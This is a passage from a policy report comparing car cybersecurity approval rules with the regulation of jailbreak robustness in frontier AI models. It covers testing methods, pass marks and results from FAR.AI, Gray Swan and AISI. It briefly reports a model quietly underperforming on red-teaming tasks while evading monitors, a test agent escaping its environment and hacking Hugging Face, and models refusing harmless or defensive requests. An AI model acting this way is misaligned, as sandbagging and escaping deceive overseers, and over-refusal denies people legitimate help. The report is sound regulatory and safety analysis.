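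The authority's sample concentrates on high risks, so it probably leaves this one out. If the sample does include it, paragraph 5.1.2 requires only a check that the documented measure is in the car, which it is. The car gets its approval and everyone has followed the rules, but nobody has tested it with a sticker that makes a 30 sign read 50, which the comparison might not detect, or driven it where the map is out of date.

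For an authority to challenge the claim, several things have to happen in turn:

chance of a real attack = chance that the assessment lists the risk × chance that the sample includes it × chance that the tester tries to defeat the measure.

If these chances were 50%, 10% and 20%, someone would attack the camera in one approval out of 100. The figures are invented, but the combined chance is small for any plausible values, and it is close to zero if the manufacturer leaves altered signs off its list.

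The sampling rule also gives manufacturers a reason to underrate risks, because assessors focus their tests on risks rated high and mostly skip those rated negligible. Assessors can question a suspicious rating, but they start from the manufacturer's account of what is dangerous.

### What an authority could already ask for

The text of Regulation 155 allows a much tougher approach. The sample of tests must focus on high risks but is "not limited" to them, so an authority may test anything it considers relevant, and it may run the tests itself. Because manufacturers must verify through their own testing that their measures are effective, an authority could reasonably refuse approval to a manufacturer that claims protection against altered signs but has never tested its camera on them.

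Each authority must also upload its methods and criteria for assessing manufacturers to a secure database, in enough detail to show the minimum performance it expects, and the others have 14 days to comment. One country could add a test with altered signs to its criteria. If the others objected and could not settle the matter, a UN working party would agree on a common interpretation that binds them all, which could extend the test to every authority or remove it.

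A manufacturer can avoid a strict authority by applying to another, because countries that use the regulation accept one another's approvals. It can also have one authority audit its processes and another approve its cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026 that the same authority must do both, so that it has all the information. An earlier comment in the same discussions warned of huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities, and noted that ordinary quality-management certificates have no such requirement. The five countries have the better argument on attacks, because whoever chooses the tests needs to know where the audit found weaknesses.

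### Italy's published method

Most authorities' methods are hard for outsiders to see, but Italy has published its own. The Italian transport ministry's *Methods and criteria* (2022) allows up to 21 days for the CSMS audit, from the first document review to the certificate, and up to 17 days for a vehicle type. At most two of those 17 days are for physical tests on the vehicle.

The ministry calls this stage the "repetition of tests". The technical service chooses some of the tests that the manufacturer or its laboratories have already done and has them repeated under its supervision. This is a good way to catch invented or careless results, but it does not cover attacks that the manufacturer never tried, unless the technical service goes beyond the usual procedure.

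Assessors score each requirement 2 (satisfied), 1 (partly satisfied) or 0 (absent). A vehicle type passes if it has no zeros, averages at least 1.7 and does satisfactorily in the repeated tests. There are eight requirements for a vehicle type, so it needs 14 points out of 16:

(6 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 1.75.

It can therefore pass with a score of 1 on both risk assessment and testing, the two requirements that matter most in Case A. A strict assessor could prevent this by giving a zero, and UNECE's text arguably requires that, since an incomplete risk assessment is a ground for refusal. Even so, the testing of security measures is only one of eight items in the score and counts the same as the choice of cryptographic modules.

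The CSMS audit has 14 items and the same pass mark. A manufacturer with nine full scores and five partial ones averages 1.64, which earns a pass with reservations and a second audit. But the ministry's report form adds one point to the total if an outside company did the tests, which lifts the average to 1.71, a clean pass. The ministry evidently values independent testing, but it lets that testing offset weaknesses elsewhere instead of requiring it for a pass.

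The guidance that accompanies the scores is better than the scores. A manufacturer fails the requirement on testing processes if it accepts suppliers' claims without checking them, or assumes that a system is secure because it has no known problems. A third party must be able to verify the basis for the manufacturer's confidence. The guidance mentions penetration testing, vulnerability scanning and fuzz testing (feeding software large amounts of malformed data), which all suit computers and networks. It also confirms that a manufacturer may rate a threat on the UN list as "not relevant".

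The team that applies all this may consist of two people. The cybersecurity expert needs five years in a technical service, in-depth knowledge of the regulation and the standards, and a course of at least 40 hours. None of these qualifications concerns machine learning, so an expert who met them all might never have seen an adversarial example.

### Deceived cameras in approval and rating tests

Other approval rules do test cameras. EU rules on intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers about speeding or helps them slow down, cover how the system reads genuine signs. UN Regulation 171, on assistance systems that steer and brake under the driver's supervision, has an annex of physical tests, according to the text on EUR-Lex. These rules cover whether the system copes with traffic, while Regulation 155 covers deliberate attacks.

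Consumer ratings go further than approval in other respects, but they don't fill this gap. Euro NCAP, which awards stars to new cars in Europe, added "robustness" to its crash-avoidance tests for 2026. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* explains that this means consistent benefits under "realistic operational variability". In two examples from Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), testers put a pole in front of the path of a pedestrian dummy. The pole is 12 cm thick in one, like a traffic light's, and 7 cm thick in the other, like a traffic sign's. These poles represent accidental obstructions, so a car can earn full marks for this kind of robustness and still fail when someone uses a printed image to deceive its sensors.

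Euro NCAP also tests the function in Case A. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026) covers cruise control that sets its speed from speed-limit information, with or without the driver's confirmation. Without confirmation, only the system's own checks can stop a misread sign from making the car accelerate. A Euro NCAP official told What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* that it used to ask manufacturers how accurate their systems were and accept their answers. It now measures accuracy on routes through at least three countries, picked at random from nine. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, notes in its *Euro NCAP* that this is the first independent check of the information on real roads.

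Until 2026, Europe's best-known rating relied on the manufacturer's own account of how well a car reads even unaltered signs. No approval or rating test seems to put a deliberately deceptive sign in front of a camera, though an authority may have tried this without publishing it. The public measurements on real cars come from academics and a supplier, and a buyer cannot find out which car the stickers fooled.

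### China's prescribed tests

China's standard GB 44495-2024 is more prescriptive. It requires a management system, as Regulation 155 does, but also sets technical requirements for the vehicle and describes how to inspect and test for them (*GB 44495-2024*, 2024). Assessors do not have to work out how to test a measure, and two laboratories should reach the same result on the same car. The standard took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Code of China's *GB 44495-2024 Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024).

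China's technical requirements cover external connections, communications, software updates and data. A hacker would break into these parts of a car, but someone who alters a sign doesn't touch them. A prescribed test covers only the attacks its drafters listed, and the annex to Regulation 155 has the same weakness. However, Regulation 155 lets an assessor go beyond the list to consider "any other relevant risk", whereas a laboratory following a test method has little reason to do so. China's approach therefore gives much better evidence about the attacks it names, but probably no better evidence about Case A.

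### The 2026 rules for automated driving

The newest UN rules move further from prescribed tests. At the UN vehicle forum in March 2026, Japan's representative described the drafts of Regulation 185 and its global counterpart as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

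The manufacturer must submit a safety case and satisfy the authority about its test environment. UN News reports that the evidence must come from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and that virtual test tools must meet separate credibility criteria. The management system is also audited. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* explains the requirements to assessors with examples. The authority can run tests to confirm what the manufacturer reports.

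This makes sense for a machine that has to handle any situation in its operating conditions. No list of track tests could represent every situation, and a manufacturer could tune a car to pass the tests on the list. A safety case also has an advantage over a CSMS audit, because it must connect each claim about the vehicle to evidence. A reviewer who reads "the camera withstands altered signs" can ask who altered the signs and how many they altered.

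Some legal systems cannot easily use the method. In its *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), the American agency NHTSA asked whether the draft conflicted with existing federal standards. Those standards must be stated in "objective terms", and two competent reviewers are more likely to disagree about whether an argument is convincing than about a stopping distance.

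### What the law asks of AI developers

The main duties on developers of frontier AI mostly follow the same pattern as Regulation 155, as the table shows.

| Rule | What it demands | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, for comparison | Process, plus tests that measures are in place | The manufacturer, then the authority by sample |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Process and adversarial testing, with no pass mark | The developer; the AI Office may run its own evaluations |
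| EU Code of Practice | Process and testing, against criteria that the developer sets | The developer and usually an independent evaluator |
| California's SB 53 | A published process that the developer must follow | Whoever the developer chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Whoever the developer chooses |
| US voluntary framework | Access for the government before release | The federal government |

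Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This goes further than what Regulation 155 requires for cameras, because it explicitly requires testing by attack. But it does not specify how much effort testers must make or what result is good enough. A developer that found a universal jailbreak would have to assess and mitigate the risk, but could argue about how much mitigation was adequate.

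The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of this. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to assess and calls for safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Signatories also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless their model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or they searched early enough and found nobody suitable. The first exception is risky for Case B, because a small change to a model or its classifiers can make a previously unsuccessful jailbreak work. Developers also decide for themselves, in advance, which level of risk is acceptable.

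California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its fullest duties on developers that have trained very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, judge whether their safeguards work and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must summarise the results and report how much outsiders were involved. The law does not require any particular test, but a developer must follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. This gives the developer some reason to keep its promises, but it also makes vague promises safer than precise ones, much as Regulation 155 rewards a manufacturer for rating risks low.

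Case B may fall outside California's SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It counts cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but a user who jailbreaks a model and directs the attack personally is providing that oversight. A developer could therefore comply without ever assessing the attacker in Case B.

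New York came closer to requiring a result. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on terms that removed this prohibition and brought the Act close to California's SB 53. The Act applies from January 2027 and, like SB 53, relies on developers to describe and follow their own safety practices.

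A federal executive order of June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that a licensing system exists in practice. In June, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its own at the government's request.

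If Lawfare is right, this is the nearest thing to type approval that AI models have, and the government can attack the product itself. But developers cannot look up the test. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding information about the framework. It makes sense to keep the attacks secret, because developers could otherwise prepare for those specific attacks. If the criteria are secret too, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed or failed because of its robustness or for some other reason.

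### Reasons to regulate the process

Attacks change faster than rules. The UN forum took about a year, from proposal to effect, to update one example of a spoofed radio message. A regulation that required testing against a fixed set of jailbreaks would be out of date before it applied. A duty to look for new jailbreaks would avoid this problem.

Fixed tests also become less useful as developers learn them. According to CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Euro NCAP wants to get away from "single point optimisations", in which a manufacturer perfects its car for one known speed and position. It now defines a range and chooses what to test within it. Volkswagen went further than optimisation by selling diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and ran cleanly only during it, a practice American regulators exposed in 2015. A developer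 could likewise train a classifier to block all 500 jailbreaks in a published test set and still be vulnerable to others.

Designs differ too. One developer may rely on classifiers, another on vetting its customers, and a third on leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A regulator would learn little about the other two from a prescribed test of classifiers, and the test might push them towards a worse design. Similarly, a sign test that suits a car with spatial memory may give misleading results for a car without it.

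A test covers only what the tester can reach. An auditor can ask the developer whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, and whether whoever is responsible for jailbreaks has the authority to delay a release. Someone who attacks the model from outside cannot find out either of these things.

### Reasons to distrust a process on paper

Process rules are weakest where the developer's documents determine what the assessor examines. Regulation 155, SB 53 and the Code of Practice all have this feature to some degree. A developer that has not thought of an attack will have no procedure for it, and an auditor who checks the developer's procedures against its documents will find no discrepancy.

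A developer can also follow good procedures and still make a product that isn't robust. The manufacturer in the map example did everything its process required, but its claim was untested because no step required anyone to try to make the camera fail. People who have spent two years building a safeguard are seldom the best at breaking it, and they are under pressure to release it on time.

Nobody seems to have measured whether auditing developers or testing products has produced safer cars. China's tests have applied for less than a year, and recorded attacks on vehicle perception are too rare to compare. The two approaches can miss different problems. Auditors can overlook a weakness that an afternoon of attacks would reveal. If a safeguard worked during a test only because one engineer happened to be on duty, the result may not show that.

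The process rules do not have to be this weak. Most of the arguments for them are arguments against *fixed* tests, which become outdated, can be gamed and favour one design. An assessor who is free to choose the attacks avoids these problems, and Euro NCAP's random routes are a modest example. The remaining argument, that outsiders can't see inside the company, is a reason to audit the developer as well as test the product.

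### Using both on Case B

Cost is one reason vehicle authorities test so little. They need a car, a track and staff on site, and Italy allows two days for the tests. Skilled jailbreak testers are scarce, but they need only an account and can make thousands of attempts in the same two days. A regulator who copied Regulation 155's balance between auditing and testing would be accepting a limit that hardly exists for AI models.

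Audits and tests suit the safeguards in Case B to different degrees:

| Safeguard | What an auditor can find out | What a tester can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Whether the developer retrains the model after it learns of a jailbreak | Whether a new jailbreak works |
| Classifiers | Which products and model versions run them | Which harmful requests get past them |
| Access limits | Whether staff checked a sample of approved customers | Whether a false application succeeds |
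| Monitoring | Who reviews the alerts, and how quickly | Whether the developer notices a planted account that behaves like an attacker's |

The planted account, in which a tester poses as an ordinary user, is an idea worth borrowing from shops that send in pretend customers. It tests the software and the staff together, and the developer cannot prepare for it if only one or two people in the company know. Someone there has to know, because otherwise the developer might report the tester to the police.

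An audit for Case B must also cover customers, because the attacker is one. According to a British presentation of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 155 makes manufacturers manage risks from their suppliers. The regulation does not define how to manage risks from the operators of automated fleets, who are customers. An AI rule copied from it would have the same gap.

Independence matters most in the choice of attacks. A developer can reasonably pay for the assessment, provide a test version of the model and ask for secrecy about working jailbreaks. If it also chooses what the assessor tries, the assessment is closer to Italy's repeated tests than to an attack. The assessor needs to be able to test risks the developer has rated as irrelevant, because those tests could reveal a mistaken rating. Readers of the assessment also need to know which claims the assessor tested with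 attacks and which it only read about.

The sixth line of the draft requirement is:

> *An assessor independent of the developer shall audit the processes behind the robustness claim, including those for vetting and monitoring customers, and shall try to defeat the safeguards that the claim covers. The assessor shall choose the attacks, may test any risk whatever rating the developer has given it, and shall have demonstrated skill in defeating comparable safeguards. Documents and the developer's own tests shall not be enough to show that a safeguard works. The assessor shall publish which parts of the claim it attacked and which it checked only on paper.*

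## Designing an adversarial test and its pass mark

An assessor who is free to choose the attacks still has to decide who will carry them out, with what access and for how long, which harms to ask about, how to score answers and what result counts as a pass. These choices can affect the result as much as the model's safeguards do. For example, a weak model could pass if its developer hired inexperienced testers for an afternoon, while a critic could make a strong model fail by asking about harms the developer never tried to block.

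### Who tests

A small expert team can pursue a promising weakness for days, although its members may share the same blind spots. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team like this, whose staff pose as attackers. Public contests attract far more people. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and a new focus on AI agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

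A large crowd may still contain few skilled attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, gives contest totals for 26 models. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 participants (26%) broke a model. Many of the others probably gave up early. Even so, a developer that recruited ten people from this crowd might get only two or three who could break a model.

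Programs can run identical attacks on every model, which makes the results easy to compare. An assessor can also use a capable model as the attacker, but then has to check that model too. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model quietly underperforming on safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that its monitors mostly missed this. An assessor who relied on such a model could judge a system to be robust only because the attack was poor.

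Assessors can check any tester, human or machine, by planting known weaknesses. A team that finds only six of ten planted weaknesses probably also misses many unknown ones, so a clean result from that team deserves less weight.

### What access the testers get

Testers should attack the product that customers use. Developers may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers, so *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends separate results for each major deployment. A test should also include the weakest setting on offer, because an attacker will choose it. FAR.AI ran most of the tests for its *AI Security Leaderboard* at high reasoning levels, but notes that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer.

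If the developer closes a tester's account after ten suspicious requests, testers can't learn whether the eleventh would have worked. Real attackers face closures too, but FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, considers them a weak defence for now because people can buy accounts from resellers (Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*). Exempting testers from closure and checking the monitoring separately with planted accounts is simpler.

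Testers may also get more access than an attacker would have, such as the risk score that a classifier gives each request. They will then find weaknesses sooner, which is useful because a test has to finish in weeks and attackers have no deadline. The assessor should disclose this extra access, since otherwise the model may look easier for outsiders to break than it is.

### How long they keep trying

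AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they needed about 10 minutes in a biological misuse test of one leading model and over seven hours in the same kind of test of another released six months later. They broke the first model with a publicly known attack but had to develop a new one for the second. By then AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

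Davies, who presented the same results, calls time a "pretty rough metric". Each figure seems to come from a single search, so luck plays a part. If search times vary like waiting times for a random event, one success after seven hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of about two to 280 hours. The seven-hour figure is therefore imprecise, but a 40-fold difference between two models is unlikely to be luck alone.

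Suppose the testers search for T hours and find nothing. Under the same assumption, they can be 95% confident that the average time to a break is at least about

T / 3.

To support a claim that experts need 100 hours on average, testers would therefore have to search for 300 hours without success. The assessor should fix the hours in advance, because a developer that could end the test at any time would end it before the testers succeeded.

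### Which harms they ask about

For one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to find one for other harmful requests. Reporting only the first figure would make the model look about 30 times stronger than reporting only the second. AISI adds that harms with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend against.

Cyberattacks are the opposite case, since defenders do much of the same work as attackers. According to Cognitive Revolution's account of the interview, Gleave says that writing a rootkit (malware that hides deep in a computer's system) is not very different from writing an operating system driver. Developers lose little by refusing borderline biology questions, but they earn much of their revenue from coding agents. A good result on biology is therefore little evidence about Case B.

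Within each kind of harm, testers should first send every request without a jailbreak, because AISI found that models answered some malicious requests in that form. They should also attempt whole projects, because the draft requirement covers help that a user assembles from individually permitted requests. A list of separate questions cannot reveal whether a model gives such help.

### What counts as a successful jailbreak

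Researchers used to count a jailbreak as successful if the answer began with something like "Sure, I can help with that". This test no longer works, because OpenAI trains its models to give a safe answer where they might once have refused. For example, someone who asks how to build explosives may get a friendly reply with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians.

FAR.AI instead uses three automated checks, which score whether the answer complies, whether it addresses what the attacker asked for, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contains. An answer is flagged as harmful only if it passes all three. FAR.AI compared these verdicts with human labels on 600 answers and found 89% agreement. The checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. They missed 11.4% of harmful answers to cyber requests and 33.3% of those to biological requests.

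Missed answers matter because FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal only if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Ignoring false alarms,

measured success rate = true success rate × (1 − share missed).

If the checks always missed a third of harmful biological answers, a jailbreak that worked every time would score 67% and would not count. The misses cannot be that uniform, since FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on an older model. But a cyber jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 85% to reach the mark.

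The 75% mark also excludes some jailbreaks that would be useful in practice. If a method works on 70% of attempts and the attacker can repeat a failed request, at least one of three independent tries will succeed about 97% of the time. A requirement for Case B should probably set a lower mark or allow repeated attempts.

Finally, an answer can be detailed and wrong. One study found that jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but more recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer frontier models. FAR.AI did not check accuracy. AISI reports that models answered nearly as accurately under the universal jailbreaks it found as a similar model without safeguards did. However, its comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours measured only how often the models complied.

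### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models, and newer versions have since replaced some of them. Its staff collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The staff drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

To save money, FAR.AI tested the attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half of the eight requests in a domain, FAR.AI tried it on 24 others, and it tried the attacks that passed that stage on all 72.

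| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |

The costs cover fees for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They also depend heavily on the formula. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens each attack cheaply before testing it in full, and $954 for one who skips that step. The $24 seems to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, whereas the other two allow for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable.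 If a regulator required a minimum cost of $500 without specifying the formula, people could dispute whether this model had passed.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses each answer to revise the next attempt, because they cost too much to run at this scale. These attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so the two models with no recorded failures can still be broken, though not easily.

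### The newest Gray Swan results

Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. These are its results for three models it reported on in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In Gray Swan's contest of 16 to 27 November, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

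These rates are low, but attackers can try repeatedly. At 1.4%, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 50 independent attempts. A success here is one break, which is less than a universal jailbreak, so the rates do not contradict FAR.AI's zeros. The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan counts every participant message in its contest totals, so the rate would halve if people wrote twice as many messages for each break.

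### Why finding no failure proves little

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For large n it is roughly 3/n (the "rule of three"), so after 1,000 failed attempts it is about 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

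At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, 1,000 attempts all fail only about 5% of the time, so an attacker who makes that many has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if all 1,000 attempts in a test fail, an attacker who makes another 1,000 could therefore still have that chance of success. The next table shows how slowly larger tests reduce the risk.

| Failed attempts in the test | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 1,000 tries succeeds at that rate |
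|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

FAR.AI's random sample illustrates how random testing can miss universal jailbreaks. If 0.3% of 100 million possible attacks were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all 300,000 of them about one time in 20.

The figure of $14,200 comes from the same rule. FAR.AI's formula divides by the number of successes, which is impossible when there are none, so the researchers used three, roughly the highest expected number of successes that is still plausible after a test finds none. If they had tested twice as many attacks and again found nothing, the bound would have doubled without any change to the models. The technical report gives the same bound wherever FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, including for biological requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the bound reflects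 the size of the test more than the robustness of the model.

These calculations assume that the attacker draws attacks at random, as the tester did. Skilled attackers do better. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert hadn't even tailored the attacks to these models. An adaptive attacker also learns from each refusal, so the upper bound from a random test doesn't apply to such an attacker.

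Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. A thousand slight variations on one attack may all fail for the same reason, in which case they reveal little more than a single attempt would.

### Pass marks compared

A regulator could choose from several pass marks.

| Pass mark | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | These testers found nothing in the time they had | At least one jailbreak exists, as it probably does for every model |
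| Maximum success rate | Most attempts of this kind fail | Some attacks in the test work too often |
| Minimum cost or time to break | Attackers with similar skills and tools would probably need a similar effort | Attackers can get help cheaply |
| Floor of known defences | The model withstands attacks that its competitors already withstand | The developer left out protection that others have |

A rule that allowed no failures would have failed every system AISI had tested by December 2025. It would also reward developers for finding lenient testers. Such a rule makes sense for attacks that every competent developer can already stop, but not for an open-ended search by experts.

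A maximum rate is easy to check but hard to interpret, because it depends on the mix of attacks. One alternative is to limit how much worse a model performs under attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, call this the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack.

They suggest that organisations set a maximum gap for each hazard before release. The gap helps with diagnosis because it separates weakness under attack from poor performance overall, but it makes a poor pass mark by itself. A model that falls from 70% to 65% under attack has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 89%, but is much more dangerous.

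A minimum cost or time comes closest to answering the question in Case B of how much effort an attacker needs. But if a model passes when an expert finds no universal jailbreak in 80 hours, and search times vary randomly as before, the result depends on luck.

| Average time an expert needs | Chance of passing an 80-hour test |
|---|---|
| 20 hours | 2% |
| 80 hours | 37% |
| 240 hours | 72% |
| 800 hours | 90% |

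The test reliably catches weak models but will sometimes fail a strong one. It also gives developers a reason to keep retaking it. A model with a 37% chance of passing on each try would have a 75% chance of passing at least once in three tries, without any improvement. Developers should therefore have to change the safeguards before a retest.

Minimum costs also need to reflect attackers' budgets. A criminal group that hopes to extort £1 million from a hospital will not be put off by $14,200, and it can reuse or sell the jailbreak afterwards. A high cost still excludes casual attackers and gives monitoring more time to work.

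FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Developers can choose their own defences. Several already use publicly described defences that meet the standard, so it is achievable. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

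Two of the four models in the July test fell below the floor. Those failures are informative because the models' developers could have prevented them by copying known methods. A pass is much less informative, as FAR.AI stresses. A floor defined by what competitors do also rises only as fast as they improve, so if the whole industry neglected one kind of attack, no model would fail for it.

### How a test goes wrong

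Developers can tune a model to a test they know. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and Scale Labs adds private prompts to the published ones in its FORTRESS benchmark. The safety benchmark from the standards group MLCommons has a practice set for developers and a separate official set. An assessor who uses both published and private items can also detect tuning. If a model blocks 99% of the published attacks but only 80% of comparable private ones, its developer has probably fixed its responses to the published examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

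Attacks also become less effective over time. FAR.AI expects published jailbreaks to work less well when copied exactly, because developers block the exact text. It therefore writes new versions based on the same underlying idea. A tester who copies old examples from the internet mostly measures how quickly the developer blocks them.

Conflicts of interest affect what testers look for and what they can publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe confidentiality agreements that suppress public disclosure. They note that independent researchers may break a developer's usage policy just by probing for harmful answers. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's way of allowing independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

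Even honest developers disagree about what to prioritize. Gleave recalls one developer that treated a universal jailbreak as a top priority and another that replied to a similar finding, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap." Testers have interests too. FAR.AI publicly ranks models and also tests unreleased ones for frontier developers, while Gray Swan is a security company with a commercial interest in the subject. A regulator could reduce the pressure on testers by collecting the fees, assigning the testers and guaranteeing their right to publish results, excluding the text of working jailbreaks.

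A model can also pass by refusing too much. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. A more serious case came after an OpenAI test agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gleave, the investigators had to use an open-weight model because the closed ones refused to help with the defensive analysis.

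Some organisations therefore measure refusals of harmless requests as well. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones in a single score, with more weight on the refusals. Scale Labs reports the two separately. Separate limits are safer for a pass mark. If refusals of harmful requests count double, a model that refuses all of them but answers only 70% of harmless requests scores 90, and so does one that refuses 91% and answers 88%. The combined score doesn't show that the first will frustrate security staff and the second will help some attackers.

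### A comparable test of Case A

A comparable test of a sign-reading camera would start with the attacker's goal, which is to make the car display a speed limit higher than the real one. The testers would need a production car of the right model and experience in deceiving such cameras. They would use published patterns and new ones that an expert designs for that car, and could put them on billboards as well as signs. They would drive at normal road speeds, with a current map and with an outdated one. They would leave some signs unaltered, because otherwise a camera that ignored every sign would pass.

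There seems to be no published price for such a test, but the study of four commercial cars gives an idea of the time, at about three minutes per run. At that pace, testers could complete 160 runs in an eight-hour day. The two days that Italy allows for physical tests would be enough for about 300 runs. If none failed, the upper bound would be about 1% per approach for the patterns they used. A test of 1,000 runs would take about a week. With invented but plausible prices, it might cost:

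| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Expert to design new patterns, 20 days at £800 | £16,000 |
| 50 printed signs at £100 | £5,000 |
| Track, car and staff, seven days at £3,000 | £21,000 |
| Total | £42,000 |

For a car model that sells 50,000 units, this comes to 84p per car. FAR.AI's random tests were cheaper. Its average costs imply roughly $3,700 in fees for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although staff time would add a good deal. The higher price is therefore a reason to test cars less often than AI models, but hardly to exempt them.

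The pass mark would have to allow for traffic, because every passing car repeats the attacker's one attempt.

### Two marks for two attackers

The test needs different pass marks for the unskilled copier and the expert in Case B. For the copier, the rule can set a floor that allows no failures, because developers already know how to stop most of what the copier can find. No developer can be sure of stopping the expert, so that mark should be a minimum search time. If Gleave's estimate of weeks is right, the best-defended models could probably meet a mark of 80 hours today, and the regulator could raise it as defences improve. Both marks should come with a limit on wrongly blocked requests.

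The seventh line of the draft requirement is:

> *The regulator shall set the pass marks, and the assessor shall fix the harms, attempts, hours and scoring method before testing begins. The assessor shall test every deployed configuration at its weakest setting and shall keep part of the test secret. The product fails if a publicly known jailbreak, or a simple variation or combination of known ones, reliably gives help with cyberattacks. It also fails if an expert who adapts to its answers finds a new universal jailbreak in less than the minimum time, or if its safeguards block more than the permitted share of legitimate requests. After a failure, the developer shall change the safeguards before any retest. An assessor who finds no failure shall publish the number of attempts, the hours spent and the highest success rate that the result leaves plausible.*

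## Keeping the requirement in force after release

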